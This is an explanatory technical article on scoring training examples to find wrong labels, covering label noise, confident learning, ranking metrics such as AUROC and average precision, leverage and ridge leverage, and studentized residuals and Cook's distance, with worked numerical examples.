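# Leverage Scores and Self-Influence for Finding Mislabelled and Atypical Training Examples

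## Wrong labels, unusual examples and how detection is measured

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from a training set of inputs, such as photographs, that each have a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Some of the labels are usually wrong, because annotators make mistakes or lack expertise, search engines return images that do not match the query, and hand-written labelling rules assign the wrong label. Rechecking every label in a large dataset is rarely practical, so teams compute a score for each training example and inspect the highest-scoring examples first. Leverage scores and self-influence are two such scores. A leverage score measures how unusual an example's input is compared with the other training inputs. Self-influence measures how much training on an example affects the model's loss on that same example, where loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. Both grew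 out of statisticians' work in the 1970s on outlying and influential data points.

Wrong labels turn up even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten of these datasets and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches.

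### What counts as a wrong label

Mislabelling is simple to define when every input has exactly one true class. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) write the true class of an input x as f(x). An example with recorded label ỹ is mislabelled when ỹ ≠ f(x), as when a photograph of a frog is labelled "cat".

A wrong label is hard to define when the input does not determine the class. A blurred photograph may be compatible with both a dog and a cat, so the truth is a probability distribution over classes, P(Y | X = x). George and colleagues consider an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and that carries the 1% label. The label need not be a labelling mistake, since about one such example in a hundred should carry it. They therefore set a threshold τ and count an example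 as mislabelled when the true probability of its label is below τ. The 1% label is an error if τ is 5% but not if τ is 0.5%. The threshold is a convention that defines what a detector should look for, but nobody can check the detector's results against it because the true probabilities cannot be observed. George and colleagues add that the convention is poorly suited to work where minority cases matter most, such as work on fairness.

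Human checkers meet the same ambiguity. For each label that an algorithm had flagged, Northcutt and colleagues asked five paid workers whether the given label, a suggested alternative, both or neither applied. The researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. They found 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A majority of workers chose the suggested alternative for only 1,428 of these, so about half have no agreed correction. In 597 cases a majority saw both classes (one image labelled "mantis" also shows a fence), in 293 a majority saw neither, and in 598 there was no majority.

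### Wrong is not the same as unusual

An atypical example is a training example whose input is rare or unusual, whether or not its label is right. Two properties are in play, and they combine freely:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical input** | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "frog" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "cat" |
| **Atypical input** | A runway seen from inside a cockpit, with part of the plane's nose in view, labelled "airplane" | The same cockpit view, labelled "automobile" |

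Northcutt and colleagues found real examples of two of the cells. One is a frog labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The other is the cockpit view, which their algorithm flagged as an error but human reviewers judged to be correctly labelled "airplane".

Someone cleaning a dataset wants to find the mislabelled examples in the right-hand column. A score that depends only on the input gives both cells in a row the same value, so it can flag the cockpit view as unusual but cannot show whether its label is right. Mistaking unusual examples for mislabelled ones can also harm the model. Rare, correctly labelled examples carry the information about thinly covered parts of the input space, and a model trained without them does worse there. George and colleagues also point out that the data may not show whether a label is wrong. If a hundred near-identical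 images carry one label and a single image carries another, the odd one is almost certainly wrong. But if only four images exist and they split between two classes, the split could reflect a boundary between the classes, a true mixture or an error.

### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise means wrong labels in a training set, and researchers classify it by what the errors depend on. In symmetric noise, the errors depend on neither the example nor its true class. With K classes and noise rate δ, each example keeps its true label with probability 1 − δ and receives each of the other K − 1 labels with probability δ/(K − 1). In a ten-class dataset with 10% noise, an image of a frog has a 90% chance of keeping its label and about a 1.1% chance of receiving each of the other nine, such as "cat" or "ship".

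In class-dependent noise, the probability of each recorded label depends on the true class. The transition matrix lists these probabilities. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". In an extreme version, pairwise noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the label of one similar class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes pairwise noise as harder to handle than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

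Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies with the particular input, so two dog photographs in the same dataset can have different chances of being mislabelled. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce such errors on purpose. In one example, they lower the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears fade and the dog looks like a black cat, a confusion that a sharp photograph of another dog would not cause.

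The type of label noise matters for any score that responds to unusual inputs. Symmetric noise affects easy and difficult images alike, so most wrong labels are on ordinary inputs. Instance-dependent noise is concentrated on ambiguous images, which often look unusual even when labelled correctly.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the average loss over the training set small, and that average includes examples whose recorded label is wrong.

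The gradient of an example's loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples average to zero, but a single example can still have a large gradient if the others cancel it.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters move. With a single parameter, the training loss is like a valley and the Hessian is the curvature at the bottom. Extra weight on one example shifts the lowest point further if the valley is gently curved than if it is sharply curved. For p parameters the Hessian has p × p entries, so even a small model with 5,130 parameters has about 26 million.

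### Two simpler scores

The simplest way to rank training examples is by their loss. One trains the model on the noisy data, computes each example's loss under its recorded label and inspects the examples with the largest losses first. The method relies on the model fitting the regularities in the data and predicting the exceptions badly, so that a small loss indicates a correct label. It takes almost no computation beyond the training itself. However, a network trained for long enough fits the exceptions too, and a wrong label that it has learned to predict has a small loss, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

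Confident learning avoids this by using only predictions from models that did not train on the example. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every example has such a prediction. They set each class's threshold to the average predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. An example is suspect when a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts. For example, if the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", an image labelled "fox" with predicted probabilities of 0.1 for fox and 0.85 for dog counts as a likely dog. Separate thresholds prevent a class with generally inflated probabilities from accounting for all the suspects. The suspects can be ranked by the probability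 of the given label minus the highest probability among the other classes, lowest first. The method assumes class-dependent noise and needs four further trainings. When human workers checked the labels it flagged across the ten benchmark datasets, 51% on average were errors.

### Grading a ranking

Identifying which labels are wrong is a separate task from estimating how many are wrong, and Li and colleagues evaluate the two separately. The measures below concern the first task. Most of them require knowing where the errors are, so experimenters commonly plant errors themselves. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, the experimenters deliberately mislabel 10% of the training data, score 5,000 training examples and treat the planted errors as the positive class, which the score should rank highest. A small flaw in this procedure is that errors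 already in the dataset count as correct labels, so finding one is scored as a false alarm.

A single case can carry the arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Change 5,000 labels, so that 10% are wrong, and suppose that the top 20% of a ranking holds 94.1% of the wrong labels, a result that Li, Li and Chen (2025) report in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*. Four measures describe such a ranking:

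| Measure | Definition | Random ranking | This ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Share of the first k examples whose labels are wrong | 10% | 47% at k = 10,000 |
| Top-fraction recall | Share of all wrong labels that lie in a given top fraction | 20% in the top 20% | 94.1% in the top 20% |
| AUROC (also AUC) | Probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one | 0.5 | 0.970 |
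| Average precision | Precision at the position of each wrong label, averaged over all wrong labels | about 0.1 | 0.796 |

The top 20% of the ranking is 10,000 images, which contain 4,705 of the 5,000 errors, a recall of 94.1%. Inspecting these images gives a precision of 47%, and the maximum possible at this cut-off is 50% because the dataset has only 5,000 errors. Inspecting 10,000 randomly chosen images would find about 1,000 errors. The 295 missed errors are among the remaining 40,000 images, where the error rate is about 0.7%.

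AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of wrong labels above it (the recall) against the share of right labels above it (the false-positive rate). The cut-off at 10,000 images gives one point on the curve, with a recall of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 11.8% (5,295 of the 45,000 right labels).

Average precision is calculated by finding the share of wrong labels among all examples from the top of the ranking down to each wrong label, then averaging these 5,000 shares. A ranking scores higher when its wrong labels are concentrated at the very top. A random ranking scores roughly the noise rate, so comparing scores between papers with different noise rates takes some care. Implementations also differ. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that programmers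 disagree on the value of precision when the cut-off is so strict that no example passes it.

Precision at k is practical to measure because it doesn't require planted errors. A person can simply check the k highest-ranked examples. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), 16 of the 20 MNIST images with the highest self-influence were wrongly labelled or ambiguous when checked by hand. That is a precision of 80% at k = 20 if ambiguous images count as hits. Recall is unknown because nobody had counted the errors among the lower-ranked images.

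### Why a high AUROC can come with many false alarms

Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one group of labels, the wrong ones or the right ones. The relative size of the groups never enters, and so AUROC does not depend on the noise rate. Precision does. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the relation as

precision = 1 − (share of right labels) × (false-positive rate) / (share of all examples above the cut-off).

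With 10% noise this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.1177 / 0.2, or 47%. If the score separates wrong from right labels exactly as well in a set of 50,000 images where 1% of the labels are wrong, the cut-off flags 94.1% of the 500 wrong labels, about 470, and 11.8% of the 49,500 right labels, about 5,825. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in MNIST.

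| Noise rate | Wrong labels | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,705 | 5,295 | 47% | 0.970 |
| 1% | 500 | 470 | 5,825 | 7.5% | 0.970 |
| 0.15% | 75 | 71 | 5,874 | 1.2% | 0.970 |

At 1% noise, the inspector meets about twelve false alarms for every error, so 0.970 does not mean that nearly every flagged label is wrong. The ranking still reduces the work from 100 images per error under random inspection to about 13. The calculation also assumes that the score's two rates stay the same at the lower noise level, but the scores of a model trained on cleaner labels could separate the groups better or worse.

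The same gap appears in a simulated case with a rare positive class in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, where AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare, and they recommend plotting precision against recall instead.

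McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule, which many people have drawn from such cases, that precision-based measures are better whenever one class is rare. They prove that when a wrong label moves above the right label just ahead of it, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap takes place. The area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, rises more for a swap near the top. The choice of measure therefore depends on how the ranking will be used. Average precision or precision at 500 suits a team that can inspect only 500 images out of 50,000, because it needs errors to appear at the top of the list. A team that must catch nearly every error, in medical data for instance, also needs to find the wrong labels near the bottom, which average precision gives little weight. McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under severe imbalance between groups,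 the precision-based measure favours improvements in the group where positives are more common. In a label audit, that would be the classes with the most errors, so a score's average precision could rise because of improvements there while the score still missed the few errors in cleaner classes.

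## Leverage: how unusual an input is

Leverage comes from linear regression, where each training example has input values and a response, which is the number the model should predict and corresponds to the label. *Influential Points*, a page of Penn State's online regression course, distinguishes outliers, whose responses are far from the model's predictions, from high-leverage observations, which have unusual combinations of input values. Leverage does not depend on the response.

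### The hat matrix

Put the inputs of n examples into a matrix X, with one row xᵢ per example and one column for each of the p parameters. One column usually consists of ones, which gives the model an intercept. The responses form a vector y. For a parameter vector b the predictions are Xb, and least squares picks the b that minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xb‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero:

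−2Xᵀ(y − Xb) = 0, so XᵀXb = Xᵀy and b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The inverse exists as long as no column of X is a linear combination of the others. Multiplying b by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Xb = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = Hy.

The n × n matrix H is called the hat matrix because multiplying y by H puts the hat on y, giving ŷ. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) credit the name to the statistician John Tukey in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*.

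Each fitted value is therefore a weighted sum of all the responses, ŷᵢ = hᵢ₁y₁ + … + hᵢₙyₙ, with weights hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ. The leverage of example i is the diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, written hᵢ, which is the weight of its response yᵢ in its fitted value ŷᵢ. If yᵢ rises by one unit and the other responses stay fixed, ŷᵢ rises by hᵢ.

The same method works for classification if we code the labels as columns of zeros and ones, one per class, and run a regression for each column. All these regressions share the same H, so an example's leverage does not depend on its label.

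### Five points and a line

Take five examples with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and fit a straight line with an intercept, so that p = 2. For a straight line the leverage reduces to

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σₖ(xₖ − x̄)².

The mean x̄ is 4, the squared distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, and they add up to 50.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

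Lowering the response at x = 10 by ten units lowers the fitted line by 9.2 units at that point. The same change at x = 4 lowers the line there by only 2 units, because x = 4 is the mean input, where the fitted value is the average of the five responses.

The general properties follow from one fact. Applying H twice does the same as applying it once, since X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. H is also symmetric, so each diagonal entry equals the sum of the squares in its row:

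hᵢ = hᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼ².

Hence hᵢ ≥ hᵢ², so hᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If hᵢ = 1, all the other weights in the row are zero and the model reproduces yᵢ exactly, whatever yᵢ is. The leverages sum to p because the trace of H equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is the p × p identity matrix. Their average is therefore p/n, or 0.4 for the five points.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) gives tighter limits. With an intercept, every leverage is at least 1/n, and an input that occurs s times in the data has leverage of at most 1/s. The upper limit matters for finding errors because unusual inputs that resemble one another lower one another's leverage. Adding a second example at x = 10, for instance, reduces the leverage there from 0.92 to 0.48. Statisticians call it masking when outliers hide one another from a diagnostic in this way.

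### How high is high?

As a rule of thumb, Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example whose leverage exceeds 2p/n, twice the average. Other statisticians prefer three times the average. In the five-point data, the first cut-off is 0.8, which flags only x = 10. The second is 1.2, which no leverage can reach, so the stricter rule makes sense only when examples greatly outnumber parameters.

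Hoaglin and Welsch also give a test based on the fact that, when inputs come from a normal distribution, (n − p)(hᵢ − 1/n) / [(p − 1)(1 − hᵢ)] follows an F distribution with p − 1 and n − p degrees of freedom. For x = 10 this quantity equals 27, a value that a given example would exceed about 1.4% of the time. Since any of the five examples could have been the extreme one, about 7% of samples of five normal inputs would contain a point this far out. This suggests that the point does not belong with the others, but does not prove it.

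Leverage is more useful with several input variables than with one, where a plot would do as well, because an example can be unusual without being extreme on any single variable. Hoaglin and Welsch work through data on ten wooden beams, with strength as the response and specific gravity and moisture content as inputs. Beam 4 has a specific gravity of 0.441 and a moisture content of 8.9, both within the range of the other beams. But the other light beams all have a moisture content of 10.5 or more, so beam 4 is the only one that is both light and dry. Its leverage is 0.604, just over the cut-off of 0.6.

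High leverage is not a reason to delete an example. If the response at x = 10 is right, that example is the most informative of the five. Removing it reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean from 50 to 5, which makes the variance of the estimated slope ten times as large.

### Directions in which the data vary little

The beam example has a general form. The singular value decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns v₁, …, vₚ of V are perpendicular directions in the input space. If the inputs are centred, these are the principal components, the directions that account for the most variation, then the most of what remains, and so on. The singular value σₖ measures the spread along direction k: its square is the sum of the squared positions of all examples along vₖ. Substituting into H gives H = UUᵀ, and

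hᵢ = Σₖ uᵢₖ² = Σₖ (xᵢᵀvₖ)² / σₖ².

The leverage along each direction thus sums to one across the examples, and each example's share is its squared position along that direction divided by the sum of all the squared positions. An example must lie far out to get a large share in a direction where the data vary widely, but a small displacement is enough where they hardly vary.

Suppose 1,000 examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An example 20 units from the centre along the wide direction has a leverage of about 400/100,000, or 0.004. An example 1 unit from the centre along the narrow direction has a leverage of about 1/10, or 0.1. The second example has 25 times the leverage of the first, even though it is 20 times closer to the centre.

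Ding expresses the same idea through the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread. If the model has an intercept, hᵢ = 1/n + Dᵢ²/(n − 1). Recording moisture in different units changes neither D nor the leverages. But directions in which the data vary little count as much as those in which they vary widely, even if the small variation is mostly measurement noise.

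### When parameters outnumber examples

Adding columns to X raises the average leverage p/n, and it can also change the order. Here are the same five inputs under polynomials of increasing degree:

| Model | p | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
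| Quartic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input x = 4 has the lowest leverage under the line and the third highest under the cubic, so how unusual an input is depends on the features. The quartic can fit any five responses exactly, so all five inputs have leverage 1 and leverage cannot distinguish between them.

The same happens whenever there are at least as many parameters as examples and the rows of X are linearly independent. The n leverages then sum to n, the rank of X, and none can exceed 1, so each must equal 1. XᵀX has no inverse when p > n, but UUᵀ still defines H. Modern image classifiers have millions of parameters and often only tens of thousands of training images, so plain leverage computed over all their parameters is useless for ranking the images.

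There are two usual remedies. One is to use fewer features, such as the leading principal components or the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. With 512 such outputs and an intercept, the average leverage over 50,000 images is about 0.01, which leaves plenty of room for differences. The other is ridge leverage, which adds a constant λ > 0 to the matrix before inverting it:

hᵢ(λ) = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ = Σₖ [σₖ² / (σₖ² + λ)] uᵢₖ².

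Ridge leverage is named after ridge regression, which penalises large parameters with weight λ. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) introduced the score for kernel ridge regression, and *Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2021) gives the sum over directions. The factor in brackets is close to 1 where σₖ² is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller, so ridge leverage gradually reduces the contribution of narrow directions instead of cutting them off. At λ = 0 it equals ordinary leverage. The scores sum to the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that the penalty leaves largely unaffected and which shrinks as λ grows.

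Which examples look unusual depends on λ. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples with a wide and a narrow direction, setting λ = 1,000 barely changes the leverage of the example far out along the wide direction, which stays at about 0.004 (400/101,000). The leverage of the example along the narrow direction drops from 0.1 to about 0.001 (1/1,010), so the wide-direction example now has the higher leverage, even though the data is the same.

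Much of the research on ridge leverage is about saving computation, where a high score is a reason to keep an example. *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (2016) approximates a large dataset by a few landmark points and selects each point with a probability proportional to its score. A point with the maximum score of 1 is certain to be kept, because the other points cannot replace it. According to Mahoney (2011), *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data*, a high score may indicate, for example, a very small cluster in noisy data or a heavily connected node in a network, neither of which is an error.

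### Leverage and the density of the data

Ordinary leverage measures how far an input is from the centre of the data, so an input with few neighbours can still have low leverage. Suppose a straight line is fitted to examples with inputs 1, 2, 5.5, 9 and 10. The middle input sits alone in a wide gap, but it lies exactly at the mean, so its leverage is 0.20, the lowest possible with five examples and an intercept. Leverage tracks the density of examples only when the model is flexible enough to bend within the gap.

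An input has high leverage when the model can change its prediction there while barely changing its predictions at the other inputs in the dataset. The Christoffel function, a tool from the theory of polynomials, makes this precise. Its value at xᵢ is the minimum of Σⱼ f(xⱼ)² over all functions f that the model can represent and that equal 1 at xᵢ. This minimum equals 1/hᵢ, so it is small when leverage is high. For example, when a line is fitted to the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, a line that equals 1 at x = 10 can stay near zero at the other four points, and the minimum is 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Among lines that equal 1 at x = 4, the flat line has the smallest sum, which is 5.

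Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, extend this to very flexible models, with a penalty λ on functions that are not smooth. For functions of d variables with square-integrable derivatives up to order s, where s > d/2, they prove that as λ shrinks to zero the leverage at a point becomes proportional to

(density at the point)^(d/(2s) − 1).

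The exponent is negative, so leverage rises as density falls. With d = 1 and s = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so a region with a hundredth of the density has ten times the leverage. The theorem covers points where the density is positive and continuous. It describes a limit, so the relation is only approximate for a finite dataset and a fixed λ.

Beckermann, Putinar and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbations of Christoffel-Darboux Kernels. I*, use polynomials to detect outliers. At degree one their score is ordinary leverage with an intercept, and higher degrees let it follow curved or irregular clouds of points. They expect a score near 1 to mark an outlier, and fully justify this for points in a plane that mostly fill a region evenly. There have to be many more points than polynomials, or every point looks isolated, as all five did under the quartic.

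### Why leverage cannot find random label errors

None of these versions of leverage uses the labels, so they provably cannot find label errors that are independent of the inputs.

If every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of its input, then ranking examples by leverage gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the inputs are fixed, and with them the leverages, and m of the n labels are wrong. Every set of m examples is then equally likely to be the wrong set. AUROC averages over all pairs of one wrong and one right label, and a pair counts 1 if the wrong label has the higher leverage, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ if they tie. When exactly one of two examples is wrong, it is equally likely to be either, so the pair's expected contribution is ½ whether or not their leverages tie.

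With one wrong label among the original five points, AUROC is 1 if the error is at x = 10, 0.75 at x = 1, 0.5 at x = 2, 0.25 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 4. The average is 0.5. AUROC varies less in larger datasets. For 50,000 images with 5,000 wrong labels, its standard deviation is about 0.004, so the AUROC of a label-free score will almost always be between 0.49 and 0.51.

The only property of leverage that the proof uses is that it ignores the labels, so the proof also applies to ridge leverage, density estimates and any other measure of how unusual an input is. Consistent with this, label-free similarity scores perform near chance on CIFAR-10. Symmetric noise meets the proof's condition, and so does class-dependent noise, including pairwise noise, if every class has the same error rate. To find such errors, a score has to use the recorded label, as Cook's distance does by combining leverage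 with the residual.

### When leverage can still help

The argument fails if unusual inputs are mislabelled more often than others. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong in the tenth of examples with the highest leverage, because annotators struggle with strange images, and 5% are wrong in the rest. Inspecting that tenth finds 40% of all the errors at a precision of 30%, compared with an overall error rate of 7.5%. Ranking by leverage then gives an AUROC of 0.66, even if leverage doesn't separate wrong labels from correct ones within either group. A rare class with many errors would have a similar effect if its inputs lie far from the others.

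Errors can also become more likely as leverage falls. When Islam and colleagues fade a dog photograph until it resembles a black cat, they shrink the differences between its pixels, which may well move it closer to the average image. Its leverage, computed from pixels, could then fall as the chance of an error rises. If errors concentrate on low-leverage inputs, AUROC drops below 0.5.

Leverage can also pick up wrong labels if the features encode the recorded labels. The simplest way to do this is to compute leverage separately within each recorded class. Suppose one class has the inputs 1, 2 and 3, another has 8, 9 and 10, and someone records the 2 under the wrong class. Among all six inputs, the 2 has an ordinary leverage of 0.32, against an average of 0.33. Among the four inputs now recorded in its class, 2, 8, 9 and 10, its leverage is 0.96. Features from a network trained on the recorded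 labels also depend on those labels, so the proof no longer guarantees a result of 0.5 for them. The result may still be no better than 0.5, since a network that has learned to predict a wrong label may place the image among ordinary members of the wrong class.

Leverage is more reliable when the input itself is corrupted. *PCA leverage* (2015) uses it to find damaged images in functional MRI, which records brain activity as a series of three-dimensional images. A scan has hundreds of images with 100,000 to 200,000 measurements each, so keeping all the principal components would make every leverage 1. The method instead keeps between 15 and 50 components and computes the leverages as the diagonal of UUᵀ. It flags an image if its leverage exceeds a multiple of the median, between three and eight times in the experiments. The median is a better reference point than the mean because the leverages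 have a fixed sum, so when damaged images take up a large part of it, the normal ones fall below the mean.

The researchers first added artificial damage to clean stretches of three real scans, including brightness spikes of 1% to 10% and head rotations of 1 to 5 degrees. The method flagged almost nothing on undamaged simulated scans. When damage was present, it missed more of the bad images as the simulated background noise became more realistic. A related method based on robust distances tended to catch more of the bad images, especially those with spikes and stripes.

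They then tested the method on real scans from a collection of more than 1,000 people, where nobody knew which images were damaged. They split each scan into halves, estimated the person's brain networks from each half and checked how well the two estimates agreed. Removing the flagged images improved the agreement, and a cut-off of four or five times the median improved it most. This evidence is indirect, because more consistent estimates don't show that each removed image was bad. In one example scan, an image that only the lowest cut-off flagged had no visible damage.

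The researchers assume that changes in the signal from neurons are tiny compared with those from noise and movement, so they treat every brain image with high leverage as a bad one. This rule wouldn't work for collections of photographs, because they contain unusual images with correct labels, such as the cockpit view.

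## Combining leverage with the residual

In linear regression, scores depend on the recorded response through the residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ. Ranking examples by residual size is similar to ranking them by loss, but it can miss wrong responses at unusual inputs, which have high leverage. Each response helps determine its own fitted value, so a wrong response at such an input pulls the line towards itself and may leave only a small residual. Two classical scores correct for this pull. The studentized residual measures how surprising a response is given the rest of the data, and Cook's distance measures how far deleting the example moves the whole fit.

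### The leave-one-out residual

Both scores start from the leave-one-out residual, yᵢ − z, where z is the prediction at xᵢ from the model fitted without example i.

Finding z does not require a second fit. Put the example back, but with z as its response instead of yᵢ. The line stays where it was, because it already minimises the squared error on the other examples and passes exactly through the new one. The hat matrix is also unchanged, since it depends only on the inputs. The fitted value at xᵢ is therefore

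z = Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼyⱼ + hᵢz = (ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ) + hᵢz.

Solving for z gives z = (ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), and so

yᵢ − z = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

At a leverage of 0.20 the leave-one-out residual is 1.25 times the ordinary residual. At 0.92 it is 12.5 times as large.

### Is this response surprising?

A large leave-one-out residual is not surprising in itself, because predictions far from the other inputs are uncertain. Suppose each response is the true value plus independent noise with variance σ². Then rᵢ has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), and the leave-one-out residual has variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ). Dividing either one by its standard deviation gives the same result. The noise level is unknown, so statisticians estimate it by s² = Σr²/(n − p), which gives the studentized residual:

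tᵢ = rᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ)).

A gross error in example i inflates s, which makes the example look less extreme. A common variant therefore estimates the noise without example i. Both versions rank the examples in the same order, but with normal noise the variant follows Student's t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows a formal test. Testing 50,000 correct responses at the 5% level would flag about 2,500 of them, so Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) suggests dividing the level by the number of examples.

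Deleting example i and refitting the model reduces the sum of squared residuals by exactly rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ), the squared score.

### Does this example move the fit?

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how much each example contributes to the estimated parameters. Replacing yᵢ by z has the same effect on the line as deleting the example, and it changes a single response by rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The fitted value at xⱼ therefore changes by hⱼᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Square these changes and add them up over all the examples. Since the squares in a row of the hat matrix sum to hᵢ, the total is rᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)². Cook's distance divides this by ps²:

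Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢ / [ps²(1 − hᵢ)²] = (tᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

An example needs both a surprising response and some leverage to get a high score. An example with zero leverage could not move the fitted line at all, however wrong its response.

Cook's rule of thumb flags an example when its Dᵢ exceeds the 10% point of an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. Deleting such an example moves the estimates outside their 10% confidence region. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the 10% is arbitrary and the rule is not really a hypothesis test.

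### One wrong response in five

The scores can give different results. Suppose the five inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the true line is y = x, without noise, and one response is wrong by five units.

In Case A, the error is at x = 4, where someone recorded y as 9 instead of 4. The fitted line is y = x + 1. The last two columns leave out the divisors s² and ps², which do not affect the ranking because they are the same for every example.

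| x | y | Residual r | Leave-one-out r/(1−h) | Studentized, squared: r²/(1−h) | Cook's: r²h/(1−h)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.61 | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1.28 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| **4** | **9** (wrong) | 4 | 5.00 | **20.0** | 5.00 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | −12.5 | 12.5 | **143.75** |

The raw and studentized residuals both rank the error first. Cook's distance ranks the correct example at x = 10 first, by a wide margin. Without that example, the wrong response is at the end of the remaining inputs and tilts the line to a slope of 2.5, which predicts 22.5 at x = 10. The correct example has a large influence because it limits how far the error tilts the line. Deleting the example with the largest Cook's distance would therefore remove the best evidence about the slope and leave the error in the data.

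In Case B, the response at x = 4 is correct, but the response at x = 10 is recorded as 5 instead of 10. The fitted line is now y = 0.4x + 1.4.

| x | y | Residual r | Leave-one-out r/(1−h) | Studentized, squared: r²/(1−h) | Cook's: r²h/(1−h)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −1.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | **1.0** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
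| **10** | **5** (wrong) | −0.4 | −5.00 | **2.0** | **23.0** |

Here the raw residual is largest at x = 4, a correct example, because the erroneous example has pulled the line down to within 0.4 of itself. Penn State's *Studentized Residuals* gives this pull as the reason for refitting the model without the suspect example. Unlike the raw residual, the studentized residual and Cook's distance both identify the erroneous example.

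The studentized residual was certain to succeed in both cases. Deleting the only error leaves points that lie exactly on a line, so the sum of squared residuals falls to zero, the lowest possible value. Cook's distance is not guaranteed to succeed. If a single response is wrong by δ and the rest fit perfectly, the error's residual is (1 − h)δ and its entry in the last column is hδ², which is 0.20 × 25 = 5 in Case A and 0.92 × 25 = 23 in Case B. Two equally large errors can therefore get very different scores, depending on how unusual their inputs are.

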